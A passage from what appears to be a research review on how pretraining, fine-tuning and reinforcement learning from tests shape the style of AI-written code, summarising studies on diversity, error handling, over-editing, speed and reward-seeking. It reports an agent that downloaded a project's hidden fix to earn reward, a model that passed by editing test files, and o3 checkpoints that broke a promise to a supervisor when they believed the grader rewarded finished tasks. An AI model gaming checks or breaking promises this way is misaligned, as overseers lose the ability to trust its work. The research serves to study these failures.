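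The models in the CoderEval study were also less likely than people to write meaningful comments within a function, and they used fewer blank lines. If base models comment less than people do, the heavy commenting of later assistants probably comes from post-training. This evidence is indirect because each prompt already described the function, which may have led the models to write fewer comments.

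None of this made the base models' code clearly worse. Two of the researchers judged it at least as good as the human solution in 86.2% of cases for readability, 79.9% for conciseness and 93.8% for robustness. Asking the larger DeepSeek-Coder for good style made its code slightly more robust, but three of the four prompts lowered the share of correct programs, in the worst case from 67% to 37.5%.

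### A narrower range of algorithms

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) asked in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* whether models also vary less than people in how they solve a problem. They define generative monoculture as a model's output varying less than the human-written source data on some attribute, such as which algorithms the programs use.

They chose 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and randomly selected 20 correct human solutions in Python for each. They then sampled GPT-4 Turbo (the January 2024 version) and Claude 3 Sonnet (March 2024) until each model had at least 20 correct solutions to every problem. This took 100 attempts per problem for GPT-4 Turbo and 200 for Claude. The open models they tried could not solve the problems.

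GPT-3.5 labelled each solution with the algorithms it used, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. They then computed the Jaccard similarity of the labels for every pair of solutions to a problem. For most problems, the models' solutions were highly similar, while the human solutions covered a wider range of algorithms.

The text of the models' solutions was even more uniform. A plagiarism detector, which compares programs by matching fragments, gave the models' solutions extremely high similarity scores, while the human solutions averaged zero on every problem. The models' code was therefore highly similar in both syntax and semantics.

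The comparison is between 20 programs from a large population of contestants and 20 from a single model. One person solving the same problem 20 times would probably repeat the same method too. The result matters mainly if many programmers rely on the same model. Even then, they may edit its output, so the result does not show that finished software has become more alike.

Less variety also came with better results. The models' attempts were correct more than twice as often as the average human submission, and their correct solutions were generally faster and used less memory. Wu and colleagues conjecture that preference training produced this shift, since people prefer correct and efficient code. Little is lost when a model drops slow methods, but typicality bias would also lead it to always pick the same one of several equally good methods, which reduces variety without improving the code.

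For code, the researchers tried to restore variety by raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1 and changing top-p, a setting that restricts each draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. More randomness narrowed the gap, but it remained large. Asking the model to act as a competitive programming grandmaster lowered its accuracy.

They tested stronger measures on a second task, reviewing 742 books. At a temperature of 1.5 with no top-p limit, only about half of Llama 2 Chat's reviews were readable. Lowering the temperature from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens did not close the gap with human reviews either. Asking for reviews in the voice of various named people helped more, but the results were still far more positive than human reviews.

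The book reviews also allowed a comparison between training stages, which the code task did not. Wu and colleagues calculated the share of books whose reviews were almost all positive, with an average score above 0.95 out of 1. The share was 2.8% for human reviews, 5.9% for the base model Llama 2, 44.7% for Vicuna, which is Llama 2 after SFT, and 82.1% for Llama 2 Chat, which also had preference training. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, a model with preference training, so some of Vicuna's positivity may have come from ChatGPT. The gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat therefore does not cleanly separate the effects of the two stages.

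Later work disagrees about how much SFT reduces diversity. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that each stage, from SFT onward, makes a model's output less diverse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training without a separate reward model, reduced it. These studies concern prose. Researchers first tested in 2026 whether SFT creates the convergence in code or reveals convergence already present in the base model.

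## Reinforcement learning from tests, 2025–2026

Preference training relies on people's judgements or a reward model's predictions of them. Code can be checked more directly, by running it and comparing its output with the right answer. The CodeRL system used test results as a training signal in 2022. The approach spread after DeepSeek introduced a simpler algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for mathematics in 2024, and then used it to train DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and competitive programming in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this history. It also reports that SWE-RL, which extended the method to real software projects, rewarded changes whose text resembled the human fix, because running the projects' code required too many resources.

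In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training.

### One step of GRPO

Suppose the training software asks a model for a function and samples eight attempts. The grader runs the tests on each one and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Five attempts pass, so the mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

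passing attempt: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77

failing attempt: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29

Researchers call these scores advantages. Training then adjusts the weights to make every token of a passing attempt more likely and every token of a failing attempt less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Developers limit the size of each change to keep training stable, and many also penalize moving away from a reference model, as in preference training. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its estimate of how much reward to expect, whereas older algorithms usually trained a second network to estimate it.

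In general, if a share p of the attempts passes, a pass receives √((1−p)/p) and a failure receives −√(p/(1−p)).

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | – | 0, or 0 for every pass |

A rare success therefore gets a large advantage, while the model learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves. When Chambon and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on test results alone, they had to skip 25% of the batches for this reason. Some teams don't divide by the standard deviation because doing so weights problems differently depending on their difficulty. Without the division, the advantages in the example would be +0.375 and −0.625.

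### What the test result leaves out

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal reward function for code. It returns 1.0 if the program passes all its tests, and 0.0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. The program's names, comments and layout don't affect the reward unless they stop the program from running.

Because every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, training still pushes on the style of each program. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a habit equally common in passing and failing attempts gets no net push. In a small group, the two rates will often differ by chance. If three of the five passing attempts describe the function, but only one of the three failing attempts does, the net push towards descriptions is 3 × 0.77 − 1.29, or about +1.0. In the next group, the push may go the other way. Over thousands of problems,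 these chance differences should roughly cancel, unless the habit itself helps programs pass.

By this reasoning, training on tests should mostly preserve the naming and commenting habits a model learned in earlier stages. Error handling is more likely to change because it affects what a program does. But the argument applies only on average, and a model's habits share the same weights, so a habit can also change as a side effect of learning something else.

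### Qwen3-Coder-Next and codex-1

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes how one developer uses test rewards. The model is meant to work as an agent, completing a task in many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. Training an agent with test rewards requires many tasks that a computer can check. The Qwen team took some from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and built runnable copies of each project from before and after the fix. It also inserted bugs into working projects, keeping a bug only if existing tests failed with it and passed again once it was removed. This produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages.

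The team first used SFT, the stage at which style was judged. Its strongest models wrote several answers to each request, and a judging model compared them in pairs for accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. The team then fine-tuned the new model on data ranked in this way. Conversational style concerns how an assistant talks to its user, not how it writes code.

The team trained four specialist models from this checkpoint. One wrote each program in a single answer, and its reward came from tests that other models had written. Many of its tasks involved using libraries or handling files, because the team wanted to go beyond contest problems. A second specialist worked as an agent on whole projects. Its reward depended on whether it completed the task, with penalties for running out of steps and for badly formatted commands, neither of which concerns the quality of the code.

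The agent also found ways to earn the reward without fixing the bug. The team had removed each project's later history, which contained the real fix, but the agent learned to reconnect the project to GitHub and download that history. The team eventually blocked any command that combined a link to the repository with a network tool. The team then trained the SFT model to imitate all four specialists, to produce a single model. Through this imitation, the final model could pick up any coding habit that a specialist had learned from tests.

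OpenAI launched its Codex coding agent in May 2025 with codex-1, a version of its o3 model trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI trained codex-1 to run tests repeatedly until they passed, but also to follow instructions precisely and to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences". The company did not explain in its announcement how the reward measured style. Reinforcement learning for code therefore need not depend on tests alone, and a habit of codex-1 could come from training on tests or from training on style and instructions. Other developers have tried rewards from linters and automated reviewers.

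### The complaint about error handling

In October 2025, Karpathy (2025) complained that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He blamed reinforcement learning and asked for better rewards when a program raises an exception.

The complaint covers habits such as wrapping a database query in a handler that returns 0 when the connection fails, so the rest of the program cannot distinguish a missing price from a price of zero. A model may also supply a default for a dictionary entry that should always exist, or check whether an object has an attribute that every such object has. These precautions can hide a fault from the programmer until it affects users.

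The usual explanation is that a crash fails a test, while a program that keeps running may pass. The table shows when this is true for the port-reading function from the first section. It gives the results of four possible tests for the single fail-fast line, the validating version, and the version that silently falls back to port 8080.

| Test | Single line | Validation | Silent fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
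| A file with `9090` gives port 9090 | pass | pass | pass |
| The server starts although the file contains `9O90` | fail | fail | pass |
| `9O90` causes a `ValueError` | pass | pass | fail |
| A missing entry causes a `ValueError` | fail | pass | fail |

The single line fails the last test because Python raises a different exception, `KeyError`, for a missing entry.

The same algorithm can teach a model to hide errors or to report them, depending on the tests. Suppose five of eight attempts use the silent fallback and three use validation. If the only test uses a valid file, all eight pass and the advantages are zero. If the test checks that the server starts despite the bad value, each fallback receives +0.77 and each validating version −1.29, so training makes the fallback more common. If the test requires a `ValueError`, each validating version receives +1.29 and each fallback −0.77.

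A fallback can also hide the model's own mistakes, such as the mistyped key `settings["prot"]`. The fail-fast version crashes, but the fallback version passes if the test checks only that the server starts, or if the settings file specifies port 8080, the same as the fallback. Broad handlers would earn extra reward whenever part of a program fails and no test checks that part. The benefit is largest for a model that makes many mistakes and cannot run its code before submitting it.

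*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) warns that model-written tests inevitably contain errors. For the single-answer tasks, the Qwen team kept the tests on which independently written solutions agreed most. This is a sensible way to remove wrong tests, but it could also turn a common habit into a requirement. For example, if most solutions return 8080 for a malformed port, 8080 becomes the accepted answer, and a solution that raises an error fails. Whether this happens often is unknown.

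No controlled study appears to show that test rewards cause models to overuse `try` and `except`. Such a study would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without tests that expect exceptions, and count the handlers each copy writes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, discusses two training mechanisms that could make code longer: length bias in preference training and a flaw in the original GRPO formula. The formula divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so it penalises each token less in a long failing attempt than in a short one. According to Kadam, nobody had directly studied how either mechanism affects code quality. Most of the extra length may be in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and it is not known whether longer reasoning leads to longer programs.

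The habit has other possible causes. Raters may like code that looks careful, and example answers may contain many error handlers. One of the base models compared with human programmers in CoderEval wrote an unnecessary check for the end of a list, so some of the caution predates post-training. A model might also add handlers because it believes that graders favour them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines this possibility using invented documents. The reward argument is plausible, and it correctly implies that error handling can change while the reward ignores readability. But Karpathy's post reports an impression, and measuring how often tests reward a silent fallback would require developers' training data.

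### Over-editing

The evidence is better on how test rewards affect changes to existing code. Over-editing means changing lines that a fix does not require. It makes a repair slower to review, and it can replace a project's own conventions with the model's defaults. The Precise Debugging Benchmark (PDB) measures over-editing by giving a model a faulty program and comparing the model's repair with a known minimal fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the benchmark's tasks, but only 40% of the lines it edited were necessary.

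In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on test results causes this. They used GRPO to train three already post-trained Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, on 5,274 Python programs that each contained a single-line bug. The reward was 1 if the repaired program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. The prompt told the model to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits, and leave correct lines and comments alone, but the reward did not enforce these instructions.

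They then evaluated the models on 1,205 new tasks. Edit precision is the share of edited lines that were needed for the repair. In a second evaluation, they gave the models 1,512 correct programs with the same prompt, which still said that the code had errors. The best response was to return each program unchanged.

| Model and training | Tasks passed | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
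|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, combined reward | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B, before training | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| 9B, tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 9B, combined reward | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 27B, before training | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
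| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 27B, combined reward | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

Training on tests alone made all three models better at repairing programs but lowered their edit precision. It also made them more likely to change a correct program, which the team describes as hallucinating bugs.

Zhan and colleagues also say that this training teaches models to edit more, which is only partly true. The 4B model's average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines on the training tasks, but on the new tasks the 4B and 9B models edited slightly fewer lines than before training, and the 27B model only slightly more. Precision may have fallen despite the shorter edits because a few very large rewrites strongly affect the average length. If these became rarer while small unnecessary changes became more common, average precision and average edit length would both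 fall. It is safer to conclude that training on tests did not teach the models to confine their edits to the fault.

The tests-only 9B model made unnecessary changes to more correct programs than its starting model did, but it broke fewer of the correct programs, 11.4% instead of 18.7%. This fits the reward, which doesn't penalize harmless rewrites but is lost entirely when the program breaks.

Some of the editing came from the misleading prompt. When the team instead asked the models to check for a bug first and return the program unchanged if there was none, the 4B starting model left 68.3% of correct programs alone, and the tests-only version left 51.4% alone. The better prompt helped both models a great deal, but the one trained on tests still changed correct programs more often.

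### Adding edit precision to the reward

The combined reward in the table is PreciseCoder, which adds a score for the edit to the test result. The score needs a reference repair for each training task. The training software puts each part of the model's edit into the reference repair in place of the corresponding part, and runs the tests. If they pass, it looks for the smallest set of the model's edited lines that still fixes the fault. These are the necessary lines. Precision, P, is their share of all edited lines, and recall, R, is the share of the faults that the model repaired. The reward combines them as follows:

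F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

reward = ⅔ · (test result) + ⅓ · F₁

For example, two repairs of a single-line bug might both pass every test, so a reward based on tests alone would be 1 for each. If the first changes only the faulty line, its P, R and F₁ are all 1 and its reward is 1. If the second rewrites ten lines, its P is 0.1, its F₁ is about 0.18 and its reward is about 0.73. In practice, the team standardised the two parts of the reward separately within each group and chose the weights so that a passing repair always had a higher advantage than a failing one.

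This also made it possible to learn from groups where test results gave no training signal. In one training run, all six attempts passed in 51% of groups, so those attempts could be ranked by edit precision but not by test results.

Training with the combined reward cut the average edit to about three lines at every model size, and the models passed about as many tasks as those trained on tests alone. They also learned to leave more correct programs unchanged, although the training data contained no correct programs. The team repeated this training three times for the two smaller models, with similar results, but trained the 27B model only once.

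Simply penalising long edits worked less well for the smaller models. One such method reduced the 9B model's average edit to 3.5 lines, but the model passed 59.3% of tasks, compared with 63.9% when trained with tests alone. Edit length is only weakly related to correctness. Before training, the correlation between making a smaller edit and passing the tests was 0.13 to 0.14. The penalty did not lower the 27B model's pass rate, so the trade-off may matter less for stronger models.

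Another approach added 1,055 correct programs to the training tasks and rewarded the model for returning them unchanged. The 4B model then left 73.7% of correct programs alone, the highest share of any 4B version, and its edit precision on faulty programs rose to 53.9%. But it passed 50.6% of the repair tasks, down from 55.1% with tests alone. The gain in precision suggests that part of the problem with the original training was that every program in it contained a bug, so the model was never rewarded for leaving a program unchanged.

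The reasoning that the models wrote before answering is consistent with this. On the repair tasks, the tests-only 9B model argued about 15 times as often as the combined-reward version that a bug must exist because the prompt mentioned one. On correct programs, the combined-reward version suggested more possible bugs but rejected more of them. The team then gave reasoning from this small model to OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, whose edit precision rose by 4.6 points without any training. The stronger model could evidently make more precise edits than it did by default.

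The improvement carried over to larger programs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects, the 9B model resolved 32.7% of issues after training with the combined reward and 28.1% after training on tests alone. Its successful changes were on average 29% longer than the human fix with the combined reward and 58% longer with tests alone. Training on tests alone shortened the 27B model's successful changes to real projects, from 62% longer than the human fix before this training to 47% longer after it, even though it reduced the model's precision on the benchmark. When the human fix was already in place, however, the tests-only 27B model broke 13.1% of the projects, compared with 11.0% before training and 8.9% with the combined reward.

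All of these experiments used Python and measured which lines changed, not the style of the new lines. They show that a reward can improve one part of a model's work while leaving another part unchanged or making it worse, and that adding the missing part to the reward can correct this. Something similar is probably true of readability, but readability is harder to define than whether an edit is necessary.

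### Rewarding speed

Tests usually don't measure speed either. Chambon and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared models rewarded only for correct code with models also rewarded for fast code. They used programming contest problems and ranked each solution's running time against human contestants' times.

Training on correctness did little to make the code faster. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 49.2% of the test problems in a single attempt after 1,000 training steps and 54.8% after 10,000. But the share of attempts that were both correct and among the fastest half of human solutions went from 22.2% to 21.1%. When a solution had to be correct and in the fastest 30% to earn the reward, the share that were correct and in the fastest half reached 39.6%, and the model solved about as many problems as before.

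When the reward depended only on speed, the 7B model solved no problems. Rewarding speed separately, even when the answer was wrong, also reduced correctness. The best results came from a single pass-or-fail reward that required the code to be both correct and fast.

To find out what the models had learned, the team compared the fastest correct solutions from two versions of CWM, a Meta model with 32 billion weights, and used a judging model to classify the differences. In 47% of the classified pairs, the solution from the version trained for speed was faster because it read input or wrote output more efficiently. In another 34%, it was faster because of small optimizations, such as stopping a loop early or avoiding a temporary list. It was faster because of an entirely different algorithm in only 1%. The judging model had trouble with many pairs and may have missed subtler improvements,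 but the models seem mostly to have learned to write more efficient versions of the same solutions.

Some of these savings came at the expense of structure. The models trained for speed tended to remove class wrappers, method calls and unused parts of an interface. A programming website might, for example, expect a solution in this form:

```python
class Solution:
    def total(self, prices):
        return sum(prices)
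```

A program that only has to read numbers and print their sum can do without the class:

```python
print(sum(map(int, input().split())))
```

The second program is a complete answer to a contest problem, but other code cannot call it as a function. The contest problems in the training set accepted programs like this, so removing the structure saved time without lowering the reward. On a second benchmark, where solutions often have to fit a given class, the team had to switch to tests that only supply input and check output.

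The speed reward may not be the only cause. Chambon and colleagues had also left instruction-following examples out of the earlier SFT of their Qwen models, which could have made those models less likely to preserve a required interface. They report seeing stripped wrappers but do not count them. Still, a speed reward would be expected to encourage this change, which runs against the usual complaint that assistants write too much structure. For a model meant for working programmers, the team recommends training on instructions again or adding a requirement to preserve interfaces.

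## Experiments that trace style to a training stage, 2026

A finished assistant has been through every stage of training, so its code alone cannot show which stage produced a habit. To find out, researchers need to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved between stages, or change one part of the training and repeat it. Several teams did one or the other in 2026, but only some of them studied code. The experiment that bears most directly on pretraining and SFT studied metaphors rather than code.

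### Similarity after each stage

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked when during training a model's answers to open-ended requests become alike. They used two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers release separate checkpoints after SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR. From each checkpoint, the team sampled 50 answers to each of 100 requests that tend to produce repetitive answers, at a temperature of 1. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The team then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to the same request. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

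| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already much alike after SFT. In the team's published sample answers to a request for a metaphor involving time, all four models compared time to a river at all three stages. The later stages also mostly preserved the ranking of requests by how uniform their answers were.

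Fortier and colleagues call the increase after SFT modest. That is fair for OLMo 3, but preference training raised the average in Tülu 3 by 0.09 to 0.10, which is hard to dismiss. The comparison also leaves out base models, because they need a special prompt to answer requests. It therefore shows that much of the convergence was present by the end of SFT, but not whether SFT caused it.

### Adding one metaphor to the training data

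To find out, the team ran its own SFT on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The training data was about 950 general requests and answers, none of which involved writing a metaphor, plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the five topics of the later test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the model was likely to use for them.

The tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic, and for most topics it used one image clearly more often than any other. It usually compared time to a river and nostalgia to a photograph. No example in the SFT data contained these images, so the preference for them probably came from pretraining.

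Next, the team added one metaphor for each topic and trained again from the base model. The new metaphors used the model's favourite images in one version and food in another, for example "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The table gives the share of generated metaphors that used the favourite image when training updated all of the model's weights.

| Topic and favourite image | No metaphor on the topic | One with the favourite | One with food |
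|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Training on one example with the favourite image made that image far more common in four of the five topics. The food images never appeared, even though the test used the exact request from the training example. The team's earlier, main runs used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. In those runs, the images ranked sixth for their topic reached only 1% to 12% after a single example. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

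The food examples did have an effect, though. The share of nostalgia metaphors that used photographs fell from 79% to 32% when the examples included one about a cupcake. Some of that drop may be chance variation between training runs, but it suggests that an unusual example can weaken a habit even when the model doesn't copy it.

### Repetition and form

The conclusion that SFT cannot introduce a pattern is too strong given the team's own results. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, the model began to use it once there were five to seven copies. These made up less than 1% of the examples, although the model went through the whole set 14 times. Fortier and colleagues reply that even a single copy is a demanding test, since the model converges on many images that never occur in its SFT data. This is a good argument about where the river metaphor came from, but it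 has little bearing on a habit that appears throughout the SFT data.

A student model that learns from one teacher's answers is often trained on thousands of examples of the teacher's coding habits. Judging by the sandwich result, a habit that common should take hold even if the base model rarely showed it.

A second result also suggests that SFT can install a coding style. The 30 added metaphors taught the model a sentence form as well as giving it practice at metaphors. When the team rewrote them in another form, "Like [image], [topic] is...", and trained again, the most common images were similar, though the model's preferences were weaker. Most of the content therefore came from pretraining, while the examples set the sentence form.

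Much of coding style is more like the sentence form than the image. A programmer can put a description above any function, whatever algorithm it uses. By analogy, SFT could determine whether a function gets a description and a usage example, while the algorithm comes mainly from pretraining. Fortier and colleagues mention that models also converged when asked to name a sorting algorithm, which fits the idea that the algorithm comes from pretraining. But the study did not involve writing or comparing programs, so the analogy remains untested.

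### Base models prompted to answer like assistants

If the convergence is already in the base model, the right prompt should produce it without further training. Fortier and colleagues tried three prompts on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. The plainest was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The second put three well-known metaphors before this text, and the third instead put an assistant's stock opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", before it.

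With the plain prompt, the base models compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. With the assistant's opening, Llama chose a river 87% of the time, OLMo chose a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen chose a thief 76% of the time. These are base models sampled at a temperature of 1, so neither post-training of these models nor a low temperature can explain the result.

The style of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt contained three very common metaphors, 99% of Llama's metaphors about time compared it to a river or a thief. With three less conventional examples, 71% used other images, of which there were 26. This matches the 2021 Codex experiment, in which buggy examples led the model to write worse code.

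This makes it more plausible that a polite request for code is enough to draw out a tidy style that the base model has already learned. The assistant's opening may not have been rare in the pretraining data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because its pretraining data contained more text that looks like instructions and answers. If some of that text came from earlier assistants, their post-training partly shaped the habits that the new model learned in pretraining. The Qwen team's use of an older model to rewrite web pages, described above, would have the same effect.

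The process was also more complicated than "reveal" suggests. Prompted as an assistant, base Llama most often compared nostalgia to a time machine and language to a bridge. After SFT, it most often compared them to a photograph and a map, but it still favoured a river for time and a shadow for doubt. The base model seems to have several strong associations, and the SFT data or the prompt influences which one it uses most. In a preliminary analysis, the team found that frequency in pretraining data did not by itself predict which answers a model converged on. It is therefore incomplete to explain the convergence as sampling that makes a model give the most common answer almost every time.

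### Counting all programs or only those that work

Studies of model-written programs seem to disagree about how preference training affects variety. According to Fortier and colleagues, a study by Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models can produce more diverse output than base and SFT models once quality is taken into account.

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each measure counts. Suppose a base model attempts a programming task 100 times and produces 20 working programs, which use 8 different approaches. A preference-tuned model also makes 100 attempts and produces 80 working programs, which use 12 approaches. The tuned model has found more distinct working solutions, but two of its working programs picked at random are probably more alike than two from the base model, because 80 programs share those 12 approaches. If broken programs also count,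 the base model looks even more varied, since programs can fail in many different ways.

The right measure depends on the use. Someone who samples a hundred programs in search of a new method wants as many distinct working ones as possible. But thousands of programmers each accept the first program that works, so the similarity between working programs matters more for the variety of public software. Wu and colleagues measured this similarity, but they compared their models with human contestants, not with base models. Their finding and that of Shypula and colleagues can both be true.

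### Tracing a habit to preference examples

A more direct approach is to look for the training examples responsible. In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo 3, described how the interpretability company Goodfire did this for the model's preference training. Ai2 publishes the preferred and rejected answers as well as the checkpoints, so Goodfire could predict before a full training run which behaviours the data would strengthen, and then check those predictions.

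Preference training had made OLMo 3 more willing to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not, and tested targeted changes to the data. With the same method, Goodfire also found that the model had become more willing to write crude fan fiction about characters who kill fish by passing gas in a pond, a change that researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for.

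A small cluster of preference examples can therefore change a narrow behaviour, even though the later stages in the metaphor study mostly did not change the ranking of requests. An average over 100 requests could easily miss such a change. Goodfire's examples were refusals and stories, but researchers could use the same method to check whether preferred programs in the dataset have more comments or error handlers than the rejected ones. Outsiders can't run that check when developers keep their preference data private.

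### Teaching a model what its grader likes

The experiments so far don't test a cause specific to reinforcement learning. A model might learn to predict which style its grader will reward and write code in that style. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its code changes. A belief here is a claim that the model has absorbed in training and may act on.

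They instilled the beliefs with invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. One collection describes OpenAI's automatic graders giving higher scores to list comprehensions, and another describes users of coding assistants preferring explicit loops. Each collection has about 4,600 documents. The team trained one copy of a model on this pair of collections and a second copy on the opposite pair, in which graders score loops higher and users prefer comprehensions. The documents never show a model writing code in either style, so imitation cannot explain a change in the models' coding style.

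They did the same for the choice between single and double quotation marks, which are equivalent in Python, and the choice between defensive and fail-fast code. Besides users, the alternatives to the grader were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law on code clarity.

The team set two parties against each other because a model taught only the grader's taste might assume that users share it. This happened in early trials. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favours comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

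#### The log-odds gap

Let f be a feature such as comprehensions, G the grader and D the opposing party. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the share of programs with the feature when the model has learned that the grader likes it and the other party doesn't. R(G_¬f, D_f) is the share after the opposite lesson. The gap is

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]

A positive gap means that the grader influences the model more than the other party does, and a negative gap means the reverse. Zero means that their influence is equal.

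The paper's clearest pair of rates comes from a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, although using the tool is the way to finish the job. Here the feature is breaking the promise. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty. After the opposite lesson it did so 9% of the time. The gap is

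ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21

For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, a log-odds gap of about 0.75. Changing the belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint, compared with about 68 in the late one.

For coding style, the paper's main text gives differences in percentage points. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b learned that the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the share of programs with comprehensions differed by 29 points between the two lessons. That difference cannot be converted to log-odds without the two rates, because a rise from 50% to 79% would be a log-odds gap of 1.3, while a rise from 70% to 99% would be 3.7. The team prefers log-odds because a habit that is already nearly universal has little room to rise in percentage points. To avoid infinite values when every program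 or none has the feature, they add one imaginary program with the feature and one without before computing the rate.

The same comparison gave a difference of 83 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It had learned to pass by editing the test files. Kimi K2.5, another open model, went only from 0 to 7 points after the same kind of training. Redwood had independently noticed that Kimi learned this kind of cheating less strongly.

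#### The trend during o3's training

The main experiment followed four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capability, with no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over the tasks and the three style features, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or European law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have widened those gaps too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on the task with the promise, but the evidence was mixed on ordinary agentic programming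 exercises.

All of these results come from one training run of one model family. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. The effect may be absent in OLMo 3, or the checkpoints may not have learned what the invented documents were meant to teach. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their recipe many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

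#### What this says about ordinary habits

The experiment shows that late o3 checkpoints adjust their style to what they have learned about a grader, but not that o3 acquired its usual style this way. The team planted the beliefs after the training in question, and chose features with no correct answer because the planted preference could then go either way. A model that switches to double quotes for an imaginary grader may still have learned its original choice of quotation marks from code on GitHub.

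This route could produce ordinary error handling only if the model already expects graders to favour error handlers and that expectation changes its code. The study did not measure what o3 expects by default. A test could compare how many handlers the unmodified model writes when it has reason to think a grader is present and when it doesn't, although a capable model might recognise such a test.

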